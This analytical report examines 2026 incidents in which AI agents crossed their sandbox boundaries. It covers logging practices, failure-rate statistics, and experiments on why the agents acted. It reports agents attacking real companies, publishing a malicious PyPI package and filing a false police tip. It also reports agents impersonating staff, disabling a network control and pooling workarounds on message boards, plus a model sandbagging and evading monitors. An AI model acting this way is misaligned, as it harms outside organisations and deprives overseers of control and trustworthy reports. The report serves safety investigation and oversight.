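For runs that last more than a day, the record should include changes to the sandbox during the run, such as a machine shutting down, and who or what caused them. A single check at the start isn't enough; in the internal research model's run, it would have shown a working target.

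### What can be published

A complete configuration record would help an attacker because it lists services, software versions, accounts and the points where traffic can leave the sandbox. Agents under test might also learn from it, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did from the ExploitGym paper.

Most public argument about containment doesn't depend on those details. Researchers can usually explain in general terms whether a boundary was broken, missing or exceeded, so each entry can have an open version and a restricted one.

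| Entry | Open to anyone | Investigators only |
|---|---|---|
| Egress | Whether the operator intended access, and whether it was available | Addresses, filter rules and the exact path |
| Shared services | The type of service, such as a package server | Product, version and location |
| Credentials | The kind of account and its level of privilege | Account names and where the keys were stored |
| Targets | Live or simulated, and the date of the last name check | Names and addresses of affected organisations |
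| Task and budget | Whether the task could be solved, the time limit and the number of agents | The solution |
| Monitoring | Real-time or later, and the share of runs covered | Detection rules and thresholds |
| Prompt | The sentences about scope and internet access | The full text |

Some restricted details could become public later. A software flaw is less dangerous once all users have installed a fix, though that may take much longer than repairing one test environment. But the organisations concerned should decide whether to publish the names of victims.

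Under this arrangement, a developer could hide embarrassing facts in the restricted version. An outside reviewer who sees both versions can guard against that. Anthropic has tried this with its sabotage risk reports, which assess whether its models might undermine the company's work or oversight. METR (2025) reviewed the evidence behind one of them and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of a later report for another review. Neither report was a sandbox record, but the same method would work for sandbox records. It works best if the parties agree on terms before anything goes wrong, and Irregular wants a framework for sharing transcripts to be in place ahead of time.

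Security concerns can't justify all of the gaps in the present accounts, because a date, a count, a model's name or a plain description of what changed would give an attacker almost no help. Irregular's post gave no dates and no total number of incidents, and described quantities with words such as "several" and "a handful". Woodward complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Google did not identify the model involved. Accounts of Meta's incident disagree about its effects. The OECD's monitor has two entries that appear to describe it. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the other company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred.

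## How can failure rates be measured?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. Researchers can count those chances as runs, as agent-hours (the total time that agents spent working), or as only the runs in which a crossing was possible, for example because the sandbox had a live connection. Without configuration records, researchers can only guess at the last count.

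### Choosing a denominator

In this invented comparison, two models complete 1,000 runs each, but Model B gets longer tasks and more sandboxes with an open connection.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average length of a run | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Runs in which a crossing was possible | 100 | 200 |
| Runs with a failure | 10 | 20 |
| Failures per 100 runs | 1 | 2 |
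| Failures per 1,000 agent-hours | 5 | 2 |
| Failures per 100 runs in which a crossing was possible | 10 | 10 |

The two models failed equally often when a crossing was possible, although Model A looks twice as safe per run and Model B looks two and a half times as safe per hour. An operator can use the rate per run to estimate next month's incidents, as long as the workload stays the same. Anyone comparing the models themselves should use the last row, because the other rates can make a model look safer when somebody else has closed the connection.

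Hours matter because runs differ so much in length. An agent may fix a small bug in ten minutes, but the timeline of AISI's most serious case, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, covers 34.5 hours. Some hours of a run are probably more dangerous than others, though, and a single hourly rate doesn't show this. For example, Anthropic's internal research model looked for other systems only after its target had shut down. If operators recorded how far into a run each failure began, researchers could calculate separate rates for the first hour and the thirtieth.

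Anthropic's figures show how much the choice of denominator can change a failure rate. In July, Anthropic reported incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 per 100,000. By September it had found a seventh run and searched roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 per 100 million. This roughly 3,000-fold drop does not show that Claude became that much safer. Anthropic explains that the larger search included training environments, many tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent launches). Most of these probably offered no way out. Even the July figure may understate the rate per opportunity, because its denominator includes every run in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not a connection was actually open.

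A laboratory can also measure failure rates by deliberately giving models an opportunity to fail. Anthropic built coding tasks that an agent could not complete without crossing its sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. This makes the comparison between models fairer because each had a reason and a chance to cross in every run. To predict failures in ordinary work, a researcher would also need to know how often such situations arise there. If they arose in one run in 1,000 and the model tried to cross in 15% of those, the overall rate would be 15 attempts per 100,000 runs.

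### AISI's 122 runs

Unusually, the published account of AISI's July 2026 test includes the total number of runs, so readers can calculate a failure rate. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%).

With so few failures, chance could have moved the result a good deal. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The simplest method takes the observed rate p and the number of runs n, then adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly for rare events. For one failure in 35 runs, the lower end falls below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, its formulas are:

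- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 10 failures in 122 runs, the interval is centred at about 9.5% and has a half-width of just under 5 percentage points, so it runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The overall rate combines results from models that behaved very differently. AISI traced both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to a single run, which leaves nine runs with such actions for Mythos 5 and none for the other five models.

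| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rate and all runs were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time. The test is therefore fairly good evidence of a difference under AISI's conditions, though it is doubtful that the runs were independent.

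None of these figures measures how often the models fail in deployment. AISI tested the models with internet access and without the developers' cyber classifiers, and it stresses that the public can't buy them in that configuration. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. AISI stopped everything within an hour of the first alert, so any run still under way had less time to fail. The confidence interval reflects only chance variation across repeats of the same test, so it doesn't account for any of these conditions.

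### What zero failures can prove

When a test finds no failures, the "rule of three" gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A model with 0 failures in 300 runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs.

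By this rule, the five models with clean records in AISI's test could have a combined failure rate of up to about 7%. But they averaged fewer than nine runs each, and the exact calculation for nine clean runs gives an upper limit of 28%. That is higher than the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5, so the test is weak evidence that any particular one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models in Anthropic's chart attacked, while a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The error bar extends from roughly 26% to 52%, about what 50 runs would produce. If the other models had 50 runs each, any one of them could still have an attack rate of up to 6%.

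### When agents influence each other

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. In AISI's test, one agent posted public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one agent's sustained activity. The 10 runs with failures therefore provide less evidence than 10 independent runs would.

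Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs and m is the number in each group of runs that may influence each other. The correlation within a group, ρ (rho), is 0 if knowing how one agent behaved doesn't help predict how the others in its group behaved, and 1 if all agents in a group always do the same thing.

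About 1,200 agents shared the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. If they are treated as one group with a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.5), or about two independent runs. Roughly 700 of the agents (58%) joined the attack. If the agents had been independent, that rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. With an effective sample of two, the true rate could be from about 12% to more than 90%.

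Adding more agents to the same board would hardly help, because the effective sample size of a single group can never exceed 1/ρ. Separating the agents would help a great deal, since 1,200 agents in isolated groups of ten would be equivalent to about 218 independent runs at the same correlation.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and researchers can't get a better one from the Hugging Face attack. To estimate ρ, they need several separate groups to see whether agents in the same group behave more alike than agents in different ones. If the shared accounts in AISI's test halved the effective sample to 61 runs, the interval around 8.2% would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

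### Searching old transcripts

A rate will also be too low if researchers miss some failures. AISI could review all 122 of its runs, using automated scans and expert readers. A large developer has too many transcripts for that, so it has to use software and AI models to pick out the ones people should read.

Anthropic has used this method repeatedly since July 2026. Its first review covered only hacking tests and missed the January incident because it left out the relevant transcripts. A search can also include the right transcript, but the reader, whether human or AI, may fail to recognise what happened in it. Better configuration records would help a developer choose which transcripts to search, but only a better reader would catch the failures missed within them.

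The wider search that Anthropic reported in September found nothing else as severe as the four known incidents. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
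- using services that shorten web addresses to get round limits on Claude's tool for fetching pages.

Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic considers them significantly less severe than the four earlier incidents, so the October report doesn't contradict the September result. But it shows why a finding of "no other cases" needs to include the severity threshold used.

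The October cases also came from a wider range of work. In one, Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photograph was taken. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the model couldn't click through a government property map as a person would, so it found access tokens and sent requests straight to the map's server. A review of hacking tests alone would have missed that run. But researchers can't calculate a rate from examples of four behaviours. For each type of task, they would also need the number of runs searched and the number in which the behaviour occurred.

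### Failures that come to light late

One of the October cases took more than two months to discover. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

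The police website flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The other cases may also have gone undiscovered for some time. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered "various prior incidents" in late September.

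Recent months will nearly always look safer than they were, because some of their failures have not been found yet. A developer can correct for this if it knows how long it usually takes to find failures. Suppose it normally finds 60% of failures within six weeks and has found 12 from a month that ended six weeks ago. It should expect to find about 20 in total. The true number is probably higher, because the 60% is a share of the failures it eventually found and leaves out any it never found.

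Changes in monitoring can also distort a trend. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic three days after the unsanctioned activity began. If a developer cut its own detection delay from ten weeks to three days, its records for the most recent months would include more failures, and its newest model could look worse than the previous one only because the developer found the failures sooner.

### Estimating what a search missed

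The share of real failures that a search finds is called its recall. Researchers can measure recall by planting known cases among the transcripts without telling the people who run the search. If the search finds 40 of 50 planted cases, its recall is about 80%. If it also finds 24 real failures, the true total is probably about 24/0.8 = 30. With only 50 planted cases, the recall could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, which puts the total between about 27 and 36.

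Anthropic's September scan found all four incidents that the company already knew about, which is something like a small test of this kind. However, a search with a recall of only 50% would still find all four one time in 16. The known incidents were also severe and lasted for hours, so they were probably easier to find than a single false form.

Planted cases need to resemble the failures that a search is likely to miss. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic reran the monitor without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had noticed and described the harm. Planted cases should therefore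 include agents that explain the harm away and agents that never mention it. Running a search both with and without the agent's reasoning would also be sensible.

Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts helps find common mistakes but is a poor way to detect rare failures. If a sample of 3,000 contained no failures, the rule of three would only put the failure rate in the rest below about 0.1%. Anthropic's software set aside more than 470 million transcripts in September without passing them to Claude, and a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 470,000 failures among them.

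Researchers can also compare two independent searches of the same records. Suppose one finds 30 failures, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 30, which suggests that it catches about 40% of all failures. If its 20 finds are 40% of the total, there are about 50 failures. Together the searches found 38 different failures, so about 12 were missed by both. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and totals up to about 60 would also fit.

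This works only if finding a failure in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. In practice, both searches tend to find the obvious failures. Imagine 100 failures, half of them obvious and half subtle, and two searches that each find 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each would find 50, with about 41 in common, and the formula would give a total of 61. Two searches by the same AI model, with similar instructions, could easily produce this kind of underestimate.

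An outside search of different records would share fewer blind spots with a developer's own search. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched data from a Portuguese web archive and from urlquery.net for traces of agents. They found two failed hacking attempts, one of them against Library and Archives Canada, and no case in which agents obtained information that wasn't already public. A developer could compare such a list with its own, but someone would have to match the entries event by event and work out whose agents were responsible. An estimate based on this comparison would also cover only failures that both searches could have found, which excludes those of agents that never used either service.

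### Severity and near misses

A single failure rate gives the same weight to a false tip in a spam folder and a break-in at a company's database. A severity scale can separate them, but it should score what happened separately from what could easily have happened. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A maintainer refused it, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Scoring only the outcome would rate this case close to the false tip, even though the project's users could have installed the code if the maintainer had accepted it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin for avoiding harm was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

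Publishing the number of failures at each severity level is better than publishing an average score, because a thousand trivial cases can hide one serious case in an average. Somebody other than the developer should also score at least a sample of the cases. Anthropic's view that its October cases were much less severe seems reasonable from the descriptions, but it was grading its own models.

Near misses need a separate count, partly because there are usually more of them. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts to cross a boundary in 300 runs and the sandbox blocks them all. The rule of three shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, but the attempts give a direct estimate of how often the model tries. Separate counts also show how often the sandbox works. If two of 40 attempts succeed, it stopped 95% of them. A combined total would hide this, and it wouldn't change if an operator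 installed a better filter that turned failures into near misses.

Near-miss counts are easy to misread, because a sandbox that doesn't log blocked attempts will appear to have none. Some near misses, such as an open connection that no agent used, involve no attempt. Their rate is more naturally measured per sandbox configuration checked than per run.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Failures per run should therefore fall in the company's next figures, even if Claude behaves exactly as it did before. To find out whether Claude has changed, researchers would need to know how often it still tries to get out.

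## Can the records show why an agent crossed a boundary?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked real companies because it thought they were part of a simulated exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September, in an alignment assessment of the incidents. In July, its researchers had inferred Claude's beliefs from what it wrote in the transcripts. For the assessment, they also questioned the models, examined their internal activity and reran parts of the same transcripts with one detail changed. They now think that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

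A transcript usually contains what an agent saw and wrote before it acted, but researchers need experiments to find out which part made the agent act.

### Five explanations

Five explanations come up repeatedly in the 2026 incidents, and each predicts something different about what the agent would do in slightly different circumstances.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
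| The agent believed the target was simulated | It stops when it learns that the target is real | It continues after acknowledging that the target may be real |
| It misread its authorisation | It stops when told that access is not allowed, even if it already knew the target was real | It wrote beforehand that the target was out of scope |
| It knew the action was forbidden and went on | It mentions the prohibition before acting, or hides what it did | Nothing it had read ruled the action out |
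| It followed another agent | It read the plan in a message before acting, and acts less often if the message is missing | It started before reading any message, or agents that work alone do the same |
| Training had made it persistent | Versions of the model with different training behave differently in the same situation | Those versions behave alike |

Several of these explanations can be true of one run. For example, training may make an agent persistent, and a persistent agent may be quicker to decide that it has permission. An explanation can also cover only part of what happened. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents in the Hugging Face attack had at some point received work from a single coordinating agent, directly or through others. Following others may explain why agents joined the attack, but not why many were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the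 message board.

A fault in the sandbox is rarely a full explanation either. Irregular reports that in the test whose fictional target shared its name with a real one, models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs even though the connection was open. Some other factor, possibly only chance, contributed to the few runs in which they left it.

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but a modest definition is enough for investigators. They can say that an agent believed its target was simulated if good evidence that the target was real would have made it stop.

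### The action that Mythos 5 objected to

Anthropic is most worried by the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The agent settled on this plan within the first 70 of its roughly 1,880 actions. At action 81, it noticed that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". Before its next action, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and would not be okay. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and carried on.

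The agent objected to real attacks and seemed to have honestly mistaken this one for a simulation. To test that explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the agent had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the agent had clearly identified about 1% as signs of a real system, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest.

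Some of that gap is reasonable, because the original agent had a prompt stating that there was no internet access and the copies didn't. But that prompt stayed the same throughout the run, so it can't explain why the agent's answers changed. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the agent committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the agent published the package, even though the agent had seen far more of the real internet by then.

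Late in the run, the harness replaced the earlier part of the transcript with a summary, as harnesses do when a transcript gets too long. The share of answers that acknowledged a possible real effect then rose back to about 40%. One plausible explanation is that the agent's record of its own actions had been sustaining the belief.

In the most telling experiment, researchers added signs that the system was real at action 67, just before the agent committed to the plan. The share of reruns in which the agent wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the agent still went ahead in roughly 45% of all reruns, about as often as before. If the agent had been willing to attack only because it believed the system was simulated, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common.

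The agent's belief did matter, however, when researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. The agent then never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The experiments make it unlikely that Mythos 5 was firmly convinced everything was simulated, or that it was willing to attack a system it knew was real. It treated any doubt about whether the system was real as enough reason to proceed, which fits Anthropic's description of recklessness.

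### Two other runs, two other causes

The same tests gave a different result for Opus 4.7. The model answered yes 89% of the time when asked during its attack whether the target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. It mostly assumed that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

Adding a domain record that showed a business several years old made no real difference, as the agent acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% when nothing was changed. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the agent only read pages or data. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. This is about as clear a case of misread authorisation as the records are likely to provide.

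It is less clear whether Opus 4.7 should have recognised that it lacked permission. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not. But such pointed questions may create the doubt they seem to reveal, and Anthropic found that wording affected the answers. Without them, the model questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. Part of the fix would be up to whoever writes the prompt. OpenAI notes that AISI considers a similar gap in its own July prompt a possible contributing cause.

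The internal research model checked more carefully. After its target shut down, it used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns. It too read the evidence one-sidedly. Its original reasoning treated 31% of the individual findings as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model judged 66% of them to be.

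The one seemingly reassuring moment in the July disclosure was when a model recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic reran the transcript from that moment, letting the model take up to ten more actions, and it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. The chance of stopping could still add up over a long run. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance, the model would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions (1 − 0.945²⁰). If its decisions were strongly linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

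### How far to trust the chain of thought

Even after its reversal, Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Investigators without access to the chain of thought have less to work with. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents left on an obscure German-language wiki during a web research task. Its compilers could tell that the agents had pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. They expected the chain of thought to reveal much more about the agents' motives, but only OpenAI had it.

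An agent's written reasoning can be strong or weak evidence of what it believed, depending on what it says. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the target was out of scope and then attacked it. This is strong evidence that they knew it was out of scope, because the remark did not help justify the attack. A statement that everything is simulated is weaker evidence, because it also serves as an excuse. Silence is weaker still, because it can have more than one explanation. The early version of Opus 4.6 never questioned its authorisation in its reasoning, which could mean that it was sure it was authorised or that it never considered the question.

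A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. Anthropic examined 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's output indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The tool's output can be made up, so Anthropic regards this as weak evidence of doubts that the model did not write down.

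There is firmer evidence that a model can intentionally mislead people who read its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out simulated sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning. Because Astra was following instructions, these results don't imply that agents in the 2026 incidents concealed their motives. But they do mean that an innocent-looking chain of thought doesn't prove that a model this capable had innocent motives.

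A model may also behave better or worse if it suspects a test. Upstox, an Indian brokerage with a news service, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected a test, an effect Anthropic called moderate. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, suspicion seems to have had the opposite effect. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those harmful runs it had said that something was fake. It usually thought the whole environment was fake, but in 24% of the harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and decided that the people were bots or actors.

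The difference may depend on what the model suspects. A model has more reason to be careful if it thinks somebody is judging its conduct, and less if it thinks nobody can get hurt, so a simulated test could produce a failure rate that is too low or too high. Anthropic concedes that the models were right when they called its own test a simulation.

### Replaying a run

The experiments on Mythos 5 and the other models used replay, which Anthropic calls resampling. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times. They then change one thing before the cut, run the continuations again and compare how often the model takes the action they are studying. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference, at least in that situation.

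A replay must start early enough for a change to affect what the agent does, and the result can depend on where the change is placed. In reruns, researchers reminded Mythos 5, near the point of its harmful actions, that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The model obeys instructions about scope and then gradually returns to its plan, but a researcher who tried only the second version might conclude that it largely ignores them.

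Researchers can also change the safeguards instead of the text. Anthropic found that the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, its coding product, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked most like an ordinary exercise. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

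Researchers can also rerun the same transcript with a different model, but the result depends heavily on which transcript they choose. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it declined to proceed in only about 23% of reruns, while the newer Opus 5 declined in all of them. At the point where the internal research model began to attack neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never declined. Anyone who had tested Opus 5 on only one of these transcripts would have badly misjudged it. Mythos 5.1 did well on both, declining in about 85% of reruns of the first and 75% of the second.

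These figures have a built-in flaw because a newer model starts from a history of actions it might never have taken. Even the original model may continue an attack partly because the transcript shows it already attacking. Anthropic also had to use a Claude model to imitate the replies of outside systems in longer reruns, and relied on AI graders to classify the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both sides.

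Replay is possible only if the developer has kept enough to recreate the situation:

- the exact model, with its settings and any separate safeguard classifiers;
- the full prompt, tool descriptions and harness version;
- every tool result in full, including any summary that replaced part of the transcript;
- a copy of the sandbox as it stood at the chosen point, or enough detail to rebuild it.

The model is the item on this list that nobody can rebuild from logs. Developers routinely retire models, and a successor with a similar name can behave very differently, as Opus 5 did. METR could not replay the deactivated model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Developers can keep a model in secure storage for investigators without leaving it in service. The outside world is harder to preserve, because the websites an agent visited will change and nobody should repeat an attack on them, so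 investigators have to rely on the recorded tool results instead.

### Tracing the behaviour to training

Researchers need earlier versions of a model as well as the final one to test whether training made an agent persistent. Anthropic had these for Mythos 5 because, during development, it trained one version partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded only accepting failure. It feared that such tasks made the model lazy, so it trained another version without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

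A later experiment supports this view. Researchers resumed training from a midway copy of Mythos 5, using a wider set of tasks of this kind. They scored this retrained copy, the original midway copy and the released model for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The retrained copy averaged 2.8, the midway copy 5.2 and the released model 4.1. The extra tasks evidently reduce the behaviour in simulations, but the experiment doesn't show that their absence caused the attack through PyPI.

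Other evidence suggests that training did not simply reward the bias. Milder forms of it became less common during Mythos 5's training, falling from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0%. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model correctly judged that a website or application was simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. Those episodes were concentrated in flawed tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. Anthropic found no single root cause, but suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

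### AISI's comparison of two OpenAI models

On 28 September, AISI reported a comparison of models in a fully simulated setting. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra, running without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

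Both models faced the same scenario, so the comparison is fairer than most. If there were enough runs to rule out chance, the result is good evidence that Astra is more likely than its predecessor to complete this attack in this scenario.

The published results are weaker evidence that Astra is more willing to attack, because a completed attack takes skill as well as willingness. Suppose both models tried in 30% of runs, and Astra nearly always succeeded while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded one time in five. The results would be about 30% and 6%, close to the published ones, even though the models were equally willing. Counting attempts separately from successes would distinguish skill from willingness, as would reading the transcripts of failed runs.

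OpenAI reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, which seems to contradict AISI's ranking. OpenAI's result comes from its own alignment evaluations, which include a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding agent, Codex. The two findings could both be correct, because a model can behave better across ordinary coding work and worse in one difficult hacking exercise, much as Opus 5 looked excellent on one of Anthropic's transcripts and poor on another. OpenAI was assessing its own product and AISI used a single scenario, so neither finding settles how Astra behaves in general.

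### An impossible task and Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested one suspected cause directly by giving agents an impossible task, with the model's built-in API safeguards on, to see whether they would take unauthorised actions. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the agents, running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had to find the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. They were repeatedly told in their instructions never to stop or give up.

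On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some posing as Epoch AI employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Trajectory Labs found out about the probing from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning.

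The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents recognised that it was a copy and reached the real site anyway. From 26 October, Epoch AI took part in further tests, knowing the agents would have internet access, and the agents targeted its live systems again. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events in all and states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs maintains that it never asked for intrusions or impersonation, but admits that it should have obtained Epoch AI's permission first and used more protections. It suspended its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

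The events of 23 October make it unlikely that the agents mistook a real site for a simulated one, since they had a simulated site and left it. The impersonation is also some evidence against the idea that they misread their authorisation, because an agent that thinks it is entitled to data has little reason to pretend to be somebody else to get it. Some agents exchanged methods through a shared message board, so they may have learned part of their behaviour from one another.

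Researchers can't tell from the October events how much the impossible task mattered. The agents on Epoch AI's site had an impossible task and were constantly urged to continue, and either could have led them to attack. Separating the two effects would take four groups of agents, with solvable and impossible tasks, each with and without the urging. Suppose 2% of agents attacked with a solvable task and neutral instructions, 3% with urging alone, 4% with an impossible task alone and 40% with both. A developer could then prevent most attacks by removing either condition. If 38% attacked with urging alone instead, checking whether tasks were solvable would prevent few attacks.

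Such an experiment doesn't need a live website. In a final phase, Trajectory Labs put the agents in environments with no internet connection and a fake control that appeared to block network access. TecnoAndroid reports that the agents disabled the control in all three complete runs. Comparing models in this way would also require a reliable record of which model each agent used. Trajectory Labs named Gemini as the model in the October events, but Epoch AI has not independently verified this.

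## What keeps developers from sharing the records?

The victim of a containment failure has its own server logs, but the developer that ran the agents usually holds the transcripts, the prompts and the exact model versions. Developers have some good reasons for keeping these private, but few of their reasons apply to the whole record.

### Trade secrets

According to METR, OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought in the public report on the Hugging Face attack, to protect its intellectual property. For the same reason, it removed some figures on the size of the data, part of the name one agent chose for itself, and some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

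Long stretches of raw reasoning are commercially valuable because a rival could train its own model to imitate them. That is a good reason not to publish 1,300 full transcripts, but it does little to justify a limit of 30 excerpts. At 50 words each, the 70 or more excerpts that METR had to paraphrase would total a few thousand words, far too little to train a model on. OpenAI may have worried that particular excerpts would reveal sensitive information, but restricting their content would then make more sense than restricting their number.

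Paraphrasing also removes exact wording that researchers may need. Whether an agent wrote that its target "is real" or "may be real" can change how researchers explain its behaviour. METR put its paraphrases in curly brackets and marked where it was unsure what the agent had meant. Readers can therefore see which passages METR interpreted, but they can't check those interpretations against the original words.

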